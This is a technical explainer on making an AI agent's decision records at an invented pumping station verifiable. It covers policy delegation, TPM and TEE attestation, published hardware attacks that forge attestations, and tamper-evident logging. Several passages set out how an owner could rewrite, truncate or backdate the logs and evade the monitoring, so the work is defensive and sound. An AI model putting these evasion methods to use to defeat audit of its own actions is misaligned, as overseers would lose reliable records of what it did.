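The AIMS draft leaves the content and format of the policy to each organisation. A policy written as code or configuration should be reviewable, versioned and evaluated consistently by different components. According to the draft's status page, last updated on 9 September 2026, an IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. AIMS is therefore further along than the individual drafts for decision records, though it is still unfinished. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS for platforms that run many agents and prohibits reusing an agent's identifier, because a grant from June could otherwise appear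 to belong to an agent created in July.

Delegation often passes through several agents. An engineer might instruct a planning agent, which instructs the agent that controls the valves. Tallam points out that ordinary policy software usually looks only at the last agent in the chain, and proposes to calculate the authority of the whole chain:

effective authority = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Here A₁ is the set of actions the engineer may take, A₂ is the planning agent's set, and so on. Each set excludes expired permissions. If the engineer may open V-11 and V-12 and the planning agent claims V-12 and V-14, only V-12 remains. An agent in the middle can therefore reduce the authority it passes on but not increase it. Tallam tested this calculation in the core of the policy software but gives only an informal argument that the wider design is correct.

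A decision record usually contains only a reference to the grant. Rampalli warns that this reference proves nothing until the verifier retrieves the grant and confirms that it covers the same action. If record 4,182 listed a grant number, the regulator would still have to get the grant from the authorisation server and check that it names V-12. Rampalli also separates the permission from the information that led the agent to act, since an agent with a valid grant can still act on a false reading.

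### Rules in plain language

Many written policies contain rules that can't be checked by comparing numbers. Zhao gives the example "discloses no identifying information", and the fields of a record can't show whether that rule was met. Similarly, the station's manual might tell staff to open V-12 only "when pressure endangers the main".

South and colleagues outline a way to turn plain-language permissions into access rules that people can inspect. The engineer who wrote the Cedar rule did something similar by hand, turning "endangers the main" into 4,500 millibars. The policy digest identifies the exact rule that resulted, but whether that rule is faithful to the original wording is a matter of judgement. The regulator could confirm that the software applied the rule exactly and still argue that 4,620 millibars was no danger to the main.

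The station could instead ask a language model whether the pressure endangers the main. This stays closer to the manual's wording, but to repeat the check, the regulator would have to rerun that model as well as the one that controls the valve. If the station uses both methods, the record should keep their results in separate fields and include the judging model's weights digest beside its output. Otherwise, a reader couldn't tell whether "allowed" came from a calculation that anyone can repeat or from one model's assessment of another model's decision.

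## How can a record show what state the system was in?

In the pumping station example, valve V-12 could have opened wrongly even if the right model ran and the right rules were in force. Someone might have altered the program that passes the model's decisions to the valve, or the pressure sensor might have jammed. An engineer might describe either condition as the state of the system, but detecting each one requires different evidence.

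Platform state is what the computer is running: the firmware (the built-in code that starts it), the operating system, the inference program and the settings. The state hash in record 4,182 covers platform state. Operating state is the situation at 03:14, including the pressure, any information about earlier decisions in the model's memory, whether the station was in automatic or manual mode, and any faults. The input hash covers only part of the operating state.

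Hardware attestation can support a record's claims about the platform state, because a chip can measure the software on its own machine. Evidence of the operating state, such as the condition of the water, is only as reliable as its source, because the chip can't measure that state.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in layers. The firmware loads the operating system, which loads the inference program. A program's report about itself is worthless if the program itself is suspect, so in measured boot each layer hashes the next one before starting it. *RFC 9334*, the IETF's attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, adds that no layer should be able to alter the measurement an earlier layer took of it.

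On many computers, these measurements go into a register in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. The register starts at zero when the computer restarts. After that, software can't write a value of its choice there. It can only ask the TPM to fold in another measurement:

new = H(old ‖ measurement)

Real values are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy version of H that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits.

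| Component | Register with approved software | Register with an altered operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, measurement 42 | 7 × 0 + 42 = 42 | 42 |
| Operating system, measurement 58 (59 if altered) | 7 × 42 + 58 = 352, so 52 | 7 × 42 + 59 = 353, so 53 |
| Inference program, measurement 31 | 7 × 52 + 31 = 395, so 95 | 7 × 53 + 31 = 402, so 02 |

The inference program is the same in both columns, but the final values are 95 and 02 because each step's result depends on the earlier steps. An attacker could bring the register back to 95 with the toy hash by substituting an inference program with measurement 24, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a program with SHA-256.

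The altered operating system can't remove its own measurement either, because the firmware recorded it before the operating system started. But the whole chain depends on the code that takes the first measurement. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, the TPM relies on other components to supply the values and does not inspect anything. If the owner could rewrite that first code, the code could report 58 for any operating system. Manufacturers therefore usually put this code in memory that is hard or impossible to change.

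Measured boot also doesn't block anything. A computer whose register reads 02 starts normally and can open V-12. (Secure boot, a separate feature, refuses to start software that lacks an approved signature.)

The final value is hard to check on its own, because every legitimate update changes it. If a computer had ten measured components, each with three acceptable versions, there would be 59,049 acceptable final values. The computer therefore also keeps an event log, a list of the components and their hashes. The regulator can combine the listed hashes and compare the result with the register. If they match, the list is the one that produced the register's value, and the regulator can look up each component separately.

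### The signed quote

The regulator is not at the station, so it needs a copy of the register that the owner cannot fake. The TPM has an attestation key, whose private half stays in the chip, and uses it to sign a statement called a quote:

quote = Sign(attestation key, {register values, challenge, restart count})

The challenge, also called a nonce, is a fresh random number chosen by whoever requests the quote. Without it, the owner could start the approved software on Monday, save the quote, load altered software on Tuesday and send Monday's quote to the regulator. The challenge prevents this because Monday's quote can't contain a number the regulator chose on Tuesday. The regulator also needs to know that the key that signs the quote belongs to this particular computer, or the owner could forward the challenge to another machine running the approved software.

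A challenge shows only that the TPM signed the quote after the regulator sent the number. The measurements in the quote can be much older. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device that saves its start-up measurements until it has a network connection and can receive a challenge. The station was in the same position during the outage. It could not have received a challenge on 3 June, so there is no quote made in response to a challenge from that day.

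A quote from each side of the outage would still help. If the station answered one challenge just before the link failed on 1 June and another just after it returned on 4 June, with the same restart count and register values, the computer did not restart in between and ran for all three days from the software it had started with. A single quote from 5 June would be much weaker evidence, since the owner could have restarted the computer with clean software the night before.

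*RFC 9334* allows two other ways to date evidence. A device can sign a timestamp if it has a clock that both sides trust, but in many trusted execution environments the only clock is outside the protected area. The other method requires a network, over which a service periodically sends every party a new identifier for the device to include in its evidence.

### Who checks the evidence

*RFC 9334* divides the work into roles, and at the station the important question is who fills each one.

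| Role | Job | At the station |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The control computer and its TPM |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The TPM's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes of approved software | The makers of the firmware, operating system and inference program |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those hashes | A checking service |
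| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | V-12's controller at the time, and the regulator in the dispute |

"Verifier" means something narrower here than "whoever checks a record afterwards". The regulator could do the verifier's job itself or rely on the result from a service that does it.

One organisation can fill several roles, which can let a suspect manipulate the result without breaking any cryptography. Whoever owns the checking service also sets its rules for accepting evidence. If the station's owner ran the service and supplied the reference values, it could list the altered operating system as approved. The system would then pass the check, with genuine signatures from both the TPM and the service.

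The regulator should therefore get the reference values from the software's makers. For common firmware, it may only need to download them, but a harness written for one station has no outside maker. The regulator might have to compile the harness from its source code and hash the result, which works only if compiling the same code twice produces identical files. The common format for publishing reference values was still unfinished in early 2026, when IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* listed the format's eleventh draft.

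The valve's controller could also check the verifier's result before it accepts a command. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the computer obtains a signed result from the verifier and sends it to the controller. The computer can store the result, so a pass from 1 June could be used throughout the outage. But a controller that accepts the same pass for three days will not detect a change to the computer on the second day. In the background-check model, the controller itself sends the computer's evidence to the verifier. That would have stopped working when the link failed, unless the verifier ran on the controller.

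### Trusted execution environments

A TPM gives little protection after start-up. An administrator may be able to change the inference program in the computer's memory, and the register will still hold 95. A trusted execution environment protects the program while it runs.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX do this for a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and restricts access to it, even by the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. At launch, the processor hashes what the host has loaded, and it can then sign a report containing that hash. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, users still have to trust AMD, its firmware and the cryptographic methods, but not the rest of the host's software.

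Large models usually run on graphics processors, which need their own protection. NVIDIA's H100 bases its protection on a component on the chip and encrypts data travelling between the graphics processor and the main processor (ACM Queue). A verifier then has to check both processors. Intel offers a service that checks a protected virtual machine together with NVIDIA's H100 or B200 processors (Intel, 2026).

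Outsiders have had difficulty examining NVIDIA's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces it together from incomplete sources and offers informed guesses about the parts its researchers couldn't test. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* likewise describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The system may still be secure, but a court expert who vouched for it would be relying heavily on NVIDIA's word.

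### Tying the signing key to the program

A hardware report describes a machine at launch, while record 4,182 describes a valve at 03:14. The record's signing key can connect the two. Reports from SEV-SNP and TDX have a 64-byte space that the protected program can fill with anything it likes, and the harness uses it like this:

1. The processor measures the virtual machine that contains the harness and model.
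2. The harness creates a key pair inside the protected memory.
3. It puts a hash of the public key (32 bytes) in the space, along with a 32-byte challenge.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the hash and the challenge together.
5. The harness signs each decision record with the private key.

The regulator checks the processor's signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the measurement with the reference value, and confirms that the report contains the hash of the public key. It then uses that key to check record 4,182. The same report can be used to check all 8,640 records. *TRACE* puts a platform measurement and a public key in the same signed record for this purpose.

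The link holds only if the private key never leaves the measured program. If the harness saved a backup copy of its key on an ordinary disk, an administrator could sign anything with it, and the report would look the same. The regulator therefore has to read the program's code to find out what it does with the key.

An ordinary TPM can similarly hold a signing key that works only while the register contains the value 95. However, other software on the same computer may also be able to use the key, because the register describes the whole machine rather than the program requesting a signature.

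### What a small site can buy

The options for the pumping station depend on its computer. Many industrial PCs have a TPM, which is enough for measured boot and quotes. The protected area on many Arm devices is too small for a language model but could hold the signing key and the code that writes the records. Protected virtual machines mostly need server processors.

Some server-class chips come in versions for industrial equipment. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a security bulletin about SEV-SNP, lists four EPYC Embedded series as affected. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 are data-centre processors, and a station that makes one decision every 30 seconds is unlikely to have one.

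Cheaper hardware can also lose a protection after purchase. The Next Web's *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* reports that a firmware update switched off memory encryption on AMD's consumer Ryzen processors, and that AMD now reserves the feature for its PRO models. Memory encryption alone isn't a trusted execution environment and can't produce an attestation report, but a station that relied on it would have lost that protection without any announcement. Measured boot would at least have shown that the firmware had changed.

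### What a good measurement misses

Like the weights digest, the start-up measurement could have been almost 35 hours old when V-12 opened. If an attacker had exploited a bug in the running inference program on 2 June, the register would not have changed. Linux can keep measuring programs and files as the computer opens them, which detects a new program but not a change to one already in memory. Measurements also commonly miss settings, such as a threshold or a sensor's scale factor, which may be in a file that nobody included.

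Approved software can also be faulty. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that attestation shows which code the machine loaded, not whether the code is correct. If the approved harness swapped V-11 and V-12 under some rare condition, every measurement would still match the reference values on the night it did so. The match would then help the owner show that it ran what the supplier delivered.

### Attacks on the hardware

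All of this assumes that no one can extract the chip's secrets. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) covers two attacks from that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, that defeat trusted execution environments on servers with DDR4 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack on machines with the newer DDR5 memory in October 2025 and summarise it in *TEE.fail* (2026). De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed another attack in September 2026, in *DDRop* (2026). KU Leuven, where researchers worked on Battering RAM, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* give costs for attacks. SGX, mentioned below, is an Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a virtual machine.

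| Attack | What it broke | Access needed | Equipment cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, including the keys that sign its attestations | Physical access to the server | Up to $1,000 | Keysight, Intel |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | KU Leuven |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and checks on NVIDIA processors | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Chuang and colleagues |
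| DDRop | Intel TDX, including forged attestations. Intel SGX and, to a lesser extent, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Under $200 | SC Media |

TEE.fail has the most direct consequences for decision records. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine with full trusted status, which let them sign a report for any software they liked. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running unprotected work, by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. If the station's harness kept its key in such a machine, the owner could extract the key in July and sign a new version of record 4,182.

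Chuang and colleagues carried out this kind of attack for less than $1,000 using second-hand parts. They report that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

Intel and AMD regard these attacks as outside what they promised to protect against, and do not dispute the results. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that it had never claimed its memory encryption protected integrity against physical attackers, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It pointed to an optional feature on newer Xeon processors that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel keeps to the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announces no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments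 through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a report from several of the Battering RAM researchers. SC Media reports that both companies also put DDRop outside their threat models. The DDRop researchers do not think a simple software patch can fix it.

AMD did make one exception, for a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the processor's security component. In its August 2026 bulletin, AMD again called the attack out of scope but issued fixes anyway. The fix for its 9005 server series is dated 10 November 2025, and the fix for the embedded version is dated 13 April 2026, so a station with industrial hardware would have waited five months longer than a data centre.

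The TEE.fail researchers later ran an automated service that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. In response, Intel updated its revocation lists, the lists of keys that verifiers should reject, but warned that a verifier with an old stored list would still accept the fakes. This matters for anyone who checks records offline. Revocation also doesn't show when a key was extracted, which makes old records hard to judge. If Intel revoked the station's key in July, the regulator couldn't tell from the revocation whether someone had extracted it before 3 June or after.

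Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 Fabricked attack works every time against AMD SEV-SNP. *Mior* (2026) describes another attack from the same project that lets a malicious host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root attestation secret from first-generation SEV-SNP processors. In all three, the adversary is the person running the host, which is the case the technology was meant to handle.

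### When the suspect owns the machine

Companies developed these protections mainly for cloud computing. A hospital that rents a server wants assurance that the cloud company can't read patients' files. The cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, and little to gain from attaching equipment to one customer's server. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes the resulting compromise, a security model that trusts the company as the owner of the hardware but not as the operator of the hypervisor, even though the same company is usually both.

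The compromise fails at the pumping station because the company that owns the building also owns the computer, has the administrator's password and is one of the three parties in the dispute. The company had sole access to the machine during the three days without a network connection and for weeks afterwards. The need for brief physical access and $200 of equipment would seriously hinder a stranger's attack but barely hinder the owner's. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that others own.

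Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own computer if it presents a valid attestation. Those networks used the hardware so that nobody would have to trust the operators, but the manufacturers assume that the operator protects the hardware. Some networks have since begun to accept only processors in known secure locations. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners use their certificates to show which machines they control. At the station, this would confirm that the computer is in the owner's building, but nobody disputes that, and it is the reason for the worry.

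The hardware is still useful. It stops an ordinary administrator from quietly changing the program, and a dishonest owner would have to plan ahead, obtain equipment and involve someone with the skill to use it. For the three parties, a locked cabinet with the regulator's numbered seal would add considerable protection, because an attack on the memory usually means opening the case. The regulator should also give less weight to a hardware report that first appeared in July than to one it received on 1 June, since an owner with an extracted key could have made the July report at any time before it appeared.

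### Readings, memory and mode

Even a flawless chip does not prove what state the system was in. The sensor turned the pressure in a pipe into an electrical signal, another component turned the signal into the number 4,620, and the harness hashed that number. The hash can reveal only changes made after the number was hashed.

Data can be wrong before it is hashed even if no one is dishonest. Suppose the station's sensor has a range of 0 to 10,000 millibars and is accurate to within 1% of that range. A reading of 4,620 then means the true pressure was between 4,520 and 4,720, so the 4,500 threshold in policy W-3 was met. If the sensor had drifted and was only accurate to within 2%, the true pressure could have been between 4,420 and 4,820, and the record couldn't show whether opening V-12 was justified. The regulator would need the date and result of the last calibration, but most record formats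 have no field for them.

A jammed sensor is easier to catch. Real pressure fluctuates, so a sensor that returns exactly 4,620 for 20 minutes, or 40 decisions, has probably failed. Each of the 40 records would look fine by itself. If the harness hashes only the readings, the input hashes would all be identical, and the regulator could spot the fault without seeing the readings. If the harness adds the time or a random salt before hashing, the hashes all differ, and the regulator needs the stored readings to spot the fault.

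Deliberate deception is harder to detect. Someone could feed a false signal into the sensor's wires, or connect a genuine signing sensor to a small test pump. The best check is to compare the reading with other measurements. If V-12 opened at 03:14 to relieve high pressure, the next few readings should show the pressure falling and the flow rising sharply. A second pressure sensor on separate wiring should have shown roughly the same value as the first. A forger would have to make all these readings agree, though an owner with three days alone in the building might manage it.

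Values can be much older than the signature over them, and Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that they are still fresh. If the harness polls a sensor every five minutes, the pressure in record 4,182 could have been measured at 03:10. The record should therefore include the time of the measurement as well as the time of the decision.

The model's memory is part of its input as well. If the station's model receives a summary of the last hour with each new reading, the same pressure could lead to different decisions depending on that summary. The harness can hash the whole text every time, or keep a running hash with the formula from measured boot:

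new context hash = H(old context hash ‖ new entry)

The running hash takes little compute, but it covers everything the model has ever received. Models can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness may drop or shorten older entries. By 03:14 on 3 June, the model's input might have included only the last 120 of 4,182 entries, and the running hash would be the same whether or not a warning from 2 June was still among them. To show what the input contained at that point, the harness needs to hash the exact text it sent to the model.

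Mode and faults are better recorded as plain fields than as hashes, because they are short and rarely secret. They can also affect who is responsible. If a technician had turned the station's switch to manual at 03:10, the model's decision at 03:14 might have had no effect on V-12, and the supplier would want that in the record. The harness can record the switch's position only if the switch is wired to the computer.

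## How can records be trusted from a device with no network?

The invented pumping station is out of contact from 16:23:30 on 1 June until the same time on 4 June. With a working link, the harness could send each record to the regulator as soon as it wrote it, and nobody at the station could change the regulator's copy. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that a machine with a constant, reliable link to a trusted one needs no other protection for its log. During the outage, the owner's computer holds both the only copy of the 8,640 records and the key that signs them.

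### The hash chain

Each record already includes the hash of the one before it, which links the whole log into a hash chain:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ i ‖ record(i))

Here i is the record's number and h(0) is a starting value the parties fix in advance. Record 4,183 contains h(4182), which depends on record 4,182 and on h(4181), and so on back to the start. To check the log, the regulator recomputes every hash in order and compares each one with the value in the next record.

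Suppose someone without the signing key edits the stored log:

| Edit | What the regulator's check finds |
|---|---|
| Change V-12 to V-11 in record 4,182 | The signature fails, and the record's hash no longer matches the one in record 4,183 |
| Delete record 4,182 | Record 4,183 contains the hash of a record that isn't there |
| Swap records 4,182 and 4,183 | The numbers and the hashes are out of order |
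| Insert an extra record after 4,182 | The extra record has no valid signature, and record 4,183 does not contain its hash |
| Delete records 4,182 to 8,640 | Nothing. The first 4,181 records are still a valid chain |

Signing and numbering each record separately would expose most of these edits without a chain. The chain's main advantage is that an outsider who keeps only the 32-byte value h(8640) can detect a change anywhere in the log, because that value depends on every record.

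If no outsider has kept such a value, the chain gives no protection against someone with the signing key. The owner could change V-12 to V-11, recompute the hashes from h(4182) onwards and sign 4,459 records again. The logging prototype in Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) processed 1,750 signed events a second on one processor core. At that speed, the owner would finish in under three seconds. The new log would pass every check, because it is exactly what the station would have written if V-11 had opened. Kodathala concedes the same weakness in the authorisation gateway's log, where a complete rewrite can be detected only if someone outside holds the latest hash.

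The remedy is a checkpoint, a short signed summary of the log so far. According to Sahu, it must contain at least the identity of the chain, the number of records and the latest hash. If the regulator had a checkpoint made at record 4,200, it could detect the rewriting because the owner's new log would give a different h(4200). A station with a link could send a checkpoint every hour, which would limit any rewriting to the last hour. During the outage, though, the most recent checkpoint anyone else holds dates from before record 1. The owner can therefore rewrite record 4,182 at any time until the link returns, 37 hours, 9 minutes and 30 seconds after V-12 opened.

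### Keys that the device erases

Schneier and Kelsey's own method, which also appeared in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), makes a stolen key less useful by changing the key after every record. Before the outage, the station and a trusted outside machine, such as the regulator's, agree on a secret starting key, A(1). For each record, the harness then does this:

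1. It computes the chain hash h(i).
2. It makes a tag from the hash and the current key: tag(i) = HMAC(A(i), h(i)).
3. It derives the next key: A(i+1) = H(A(i)).
4. It erases A(i).

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so A(4183) is no help in finding A(4182). The regulator still has A(1), so it can compute all the keys in order and check the tags.

Suppose an intruder takes over the computer at 04:00:10 on 3 June, just after record 4,274. The intruder finds A(4275) on the machine and can write anything from then on, but can't make a valid tag for a new version of record 4,182, because the key for that record no longer exists. The intruder can delete old records but not replace them. The regulator will notice the deletion only when the station next makes contact.

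The log doesn't reliably show when an intruder took over. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful attacker could log a fake attack hours after the real one. An intruder who took control at 02:00 could write a break-in alarm at 04:00, and record 4,182, written in between, would then appear to come from before the break-in.

The method is weaker still against the owner, because it assumes that the machine erases its keys. In a mailing-list message in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey cautions that such logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes them. The owner could copy A(1) before the outage, recreate all 8,640 keys later and rewrite everything. Keeping the keys inside a protected chip would make this harder. The regulator also has A(1), so the owner could accuse the regulator of forging the log. Kelsey mentions a later version by Jason Holt that avoids this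 problem by using digital signatures, so the regulator needs only public keys.

Crosby and Wallach distinguish a machine that can be trusted until someone breaks in from one that should never be trusted, and they consider the second assumption more realistic for logs. Both threats apply at the station. Erasing keys protects well against a burglar who arrives on 3 June, but very little against an owner who planned ahead on 1 June.

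### Old copies and missing endings

Restoring an old copy of the disk can also bring back erased keys. The owner could copy the whole disk at 03:00:10 on 3 June, after record 4,154, let the station run for 20 minutes and then restore the copy. The log would again end at record 4,154, and the current key would be A(4155). The owner could then write 40 replacement records, none showing V-12 opening, and their tags and hashes would all be valid.

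A hardware counter is meant to stop this. It is a number inside a chip that software can increase but never decrease. For it to be useful, the chip must sign the number together with the record's hash:

stamp(i) = Sign(chip key, {counter, h(i)})

If the counter goes up by one for each record, the original records 4,155 to 4,194 used up the values 4,155 to 4,194. Restoring the disk doesn't reset the counter in the chip, so the 40 replacements would get 4,195 to 4,234, and the regulator would see the jump.

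A small jump can be innocent, since one number will be missing if the power fails after the counter goes up but before the disk saves the record. A jump of 40 is much harder to explain, but the counter can't show what the missing records contained. It also can't detect a record that was false when it was written, since a harness that wrote "V-11" at 03:14 would still get a valid stamp. The counter would go up more than a million times a year at this station, so the owner would need a chip whose memory can survive that many changes.

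Cutting off the end of the log is easier than any of this, because it requires neither a key nor an old copy. Regular "still running" entries make the missing end noticeable. The station already has the equivalent, since it records a decision every 30 seconds even when nothing changes. If its log stopped at record 4,181 but the computer responded normally over the network on 4 June, the owner would have to explain a 37-hour gap.

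The owner might answer that the computer had crashed, and the missing entries would not disprove this. Someone with the current key could also keep writing "still running" and leave out everything else. To close a log properly, Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a final entry and destroy the last key, so nobody who takes over later can shorten the log and close it again at an earlier point. They also have the machine log a failed start, because an intruder could otherwise delete the entire log and claim that logging never began.

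### Checkpoints without a network

A station with no network can still put a checkpoint out of the owner's reach. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion takes something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout, because no cryptographic method can do it. They give the example of Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. The pumping station could have a small printer in a cabinet under the regulator's seal and print the latest hash every hour. To rewrite record 4,182 unnoticed, the owner would also have to break the seal and forge the printout.

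A visitor can also carry a checkpoint away. Schneier and Kelsey describe versions of their method in which couriers take the opening messages back and forth on diskettes or someone reads them over a telephone. They estimate that 22 digits would be enough for the telephone version, with the hash cut to 20 digits. They warn that a hash this short gives no protection against someone who searches for two messages with the same digits. This matters if the owner is a suspect, because finding two logs whose hashes share 20 digits takes roughly ten billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage. The owner could then read out the digits on 3 June and choose between the two logs in July. Reading out the full hash, 64 characters in hexadecimal, takes another minute and prevents this.

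Two offline devices can also exchange hashes, an arrangement Schneier and Kelsey call a "hash lattice". One device sends its latest hash and the time to the other. The second device checks that the time is about right, writes both into its own log and sends back its own latest hash, which the first device records. If the pumping station did this every hour with a neighbouring station over a local radio link, the owner would have to rewrite both logs to change record 4,182. That is a serious obstacle if another company runs the neighbouring station, but not if the same owner has the keys to both.

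### Merkle trees

Once the regulator has a checkpoint, it may want to check record 4,182 without reading all the others. A hash chain makes this awkward because the regulator needs all 4,458 later records to compute h(8640) from record 4,182. For three days' records this is only a few megabytes, but the owner has to reveal every later record, and the amount grows with the log.

A Merkle tree replaces the long chain with a short path. It is the structure that Farley's commitment mode uses to reveal one field of a record, except that here the software hashes whole records in pairs and puts the root in the checkpoint. In a log of eight records, the owner can prove that record 3 is present with three hashes:

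- the hash of record 4;
- the combined hash of records 1 and 2;
- the combined hash of records 5 to 8.

If anyone has changed record 3, the regulator will get a different root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The station's 8,640 records are more than 2¹³ (8,192) but fewer than 2¹⁴ (16,384), so a proof for record 4,182 needs 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. A proof for a record in a full year's log would need 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of 3 KB, where a hash chain might need 800 MB.

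Crosby and Wallach also use the tree to compare two checkpoints with an "incremental proof", which contains just enough hashes to rebuild both the old root and the new one. This shows that the newer log begins with the same records as the older one. With checkpoints from 1 June and 4 June, the station could prove that nobody had altered the records from before the outage. If the owner had restored an old copy and continued from there, the log would have split into two branches, and no valid proof could connect a checkpoint from the abandoned branch to the new log.

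However, somebody has to hold that earlier checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach require whoever submits an event to pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. If a log's keeper knows that nobody will audit an event, the keeper can change it without being caught. During the outage, the owner could do this to all 8,640 records. A Merkle tree reduces the work of checking them afterwards, but it doesn't shorten the time the owner has to rewrite them.

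### PunkGo

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that keeps a Merkle tree of what AI agents do on a person's own computer. Agents submit each action to PunkGo's kernel, which checks whether the agent has permission, adds the action to the log, updates the tree and returns a receipt. In one test, Zhang bypassed the kernel and altered the third of five log entries directly in the database. The proof for that entry then failed against the tree's original root.

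With 10,000 entries in the log, a proof took up 448 bytes, the same as at the pumping station. The median time to process an action was between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, depending on the type of action, and the kernel handled about 400 actions a second. Zhang measured this on a fast desktop computer with 64 GB of memory and a new, empty database, so a small industrial computer with a long log would be slower. But even a computer a thousand times slower would finish each of the station's records in about 1.3 seconds, well before the next one was due.

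PunkGo slows down as the log grows, because this version loads every stored hash whenever it adds an entry or makes a proof. Making a proof took 0.03 milliseconds with ten entries and 19 milliseconds with 10,000, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical. That test had to add entries as fast as possible, which the station never does. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of entries, a proof from a full year's log would take about two seconds.

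The more serious limit is that Zhang explicitly excludes an attacker with root access (full administrative control of the computer). Such an attacker could stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild the whole tree. Zhang proposes two defences: a trusted execution environment and regular publication of the tree's root to an outside party. PunkGo has neither yet, although it can export signed checkpoints.

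The exclusion makes sense for PunkGo, which is meant to protect people from agents running on their own machines. A person who rewrites the log of their own agent mostly deceives themselves. At the pumping station, however, the owner has root access, and two other parties depend on the log.

### When was record 4,182 written?

The chain can fix the order of the records much more firmly than their times. Suppose the regulator sends the station a fresh random number at 16:23:30 on 1 June, just before the link fails, and the station uses it as h(0). Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the whole chain must be newer than that. When the link returns, an outside service signs the final hash together with the current time. As Sahu explains, a time-stamp of this kind sets a latest possible time for the records. An outsider then knows that:

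1 June, 16:23:30 < time of record 4,182 < 4 June, 16:23:30

The outsider also knows that record 4,182 comes after record 4,181, because each hash requires the previous one. But nothing in the chain shows how much time passed between them. At PunkGo's speed, the owner could write all 8,640 records in 22 seconds on the afternoon of 4 June and give each one a plausible time. The station's signature on "03:14:00" doesn't help because, as Chueayen points out, it shows that the signer signed that value but not when.

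Visits from the regulator would narrow the range. Suppose a technician came at noon on 2 June and again at noon on 3 June, each time entering a fresh random number into the log and taking away a checkpoint. Record 4,182 would then have to fall within the 24 hours between the visits. The technician needs to do both because the random number sets the earliest possible time and the checkpoint sets the latest.

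A protected clock narrows the range far more. It is a timer inside a chip, and the station's software can't set it back. The chip signs the time together with each record's hash, and the harness includes that signature in the next record. The chip signed record 4,181 at 03:13:30 and record 4,182 at 03:14:00. Record 4,182 contains the first signature and is covered by the second, so it must have been completed between those times. As long as the chip is sound, the range shrinks from 72 hours to 30 seconds.

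Someone must set the clock correctly before the link fails, and the clock will drift afterwards. A clock that gains or loses 50 millionths of a second every second would be about 13 seconds out after 72 hours. The regulator can measure the total drift on 4 June and allow for it. A power cut is more troublesome if it also stops the timer, because the log then can't show how long the gap was.

Even a perfect clock shows only when the record was written, not when the valve opened. The harness could open V-12 at 02:50 and write the record at 03:14. But an owner who wanted a false record would have had to write it that night, weeks before the dispute began.

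### Keys and policies that nobody can refresh

A regulator who has the right public key can easily check a signature offline, but the key must come from somewhere other than the record. At the station, the regulator could collect it in person when the equipment is installed. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) requires the operator to register the key with an independent record keeper before sending the first record, and to replace the key at least once a year.

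If the station's key is due for replacement during an expected outage, the station should replace it before the outage or wait until after. If it made a new key on 2 June, during the outage, and signed it with the old one, the regulator could trace the new key to the old one, but a thief with the old key could also sign a new key.

The regulator also needs to know whether the certificate issuer has revoked the key. If the owner reported on 2 June that the station's key was stolen, the issuer could add it to a revocation list, but the valve's controller would go on accepting commands signed with it until 4 June. Offline checking software should therefore show the date of its revocation list next to the result.

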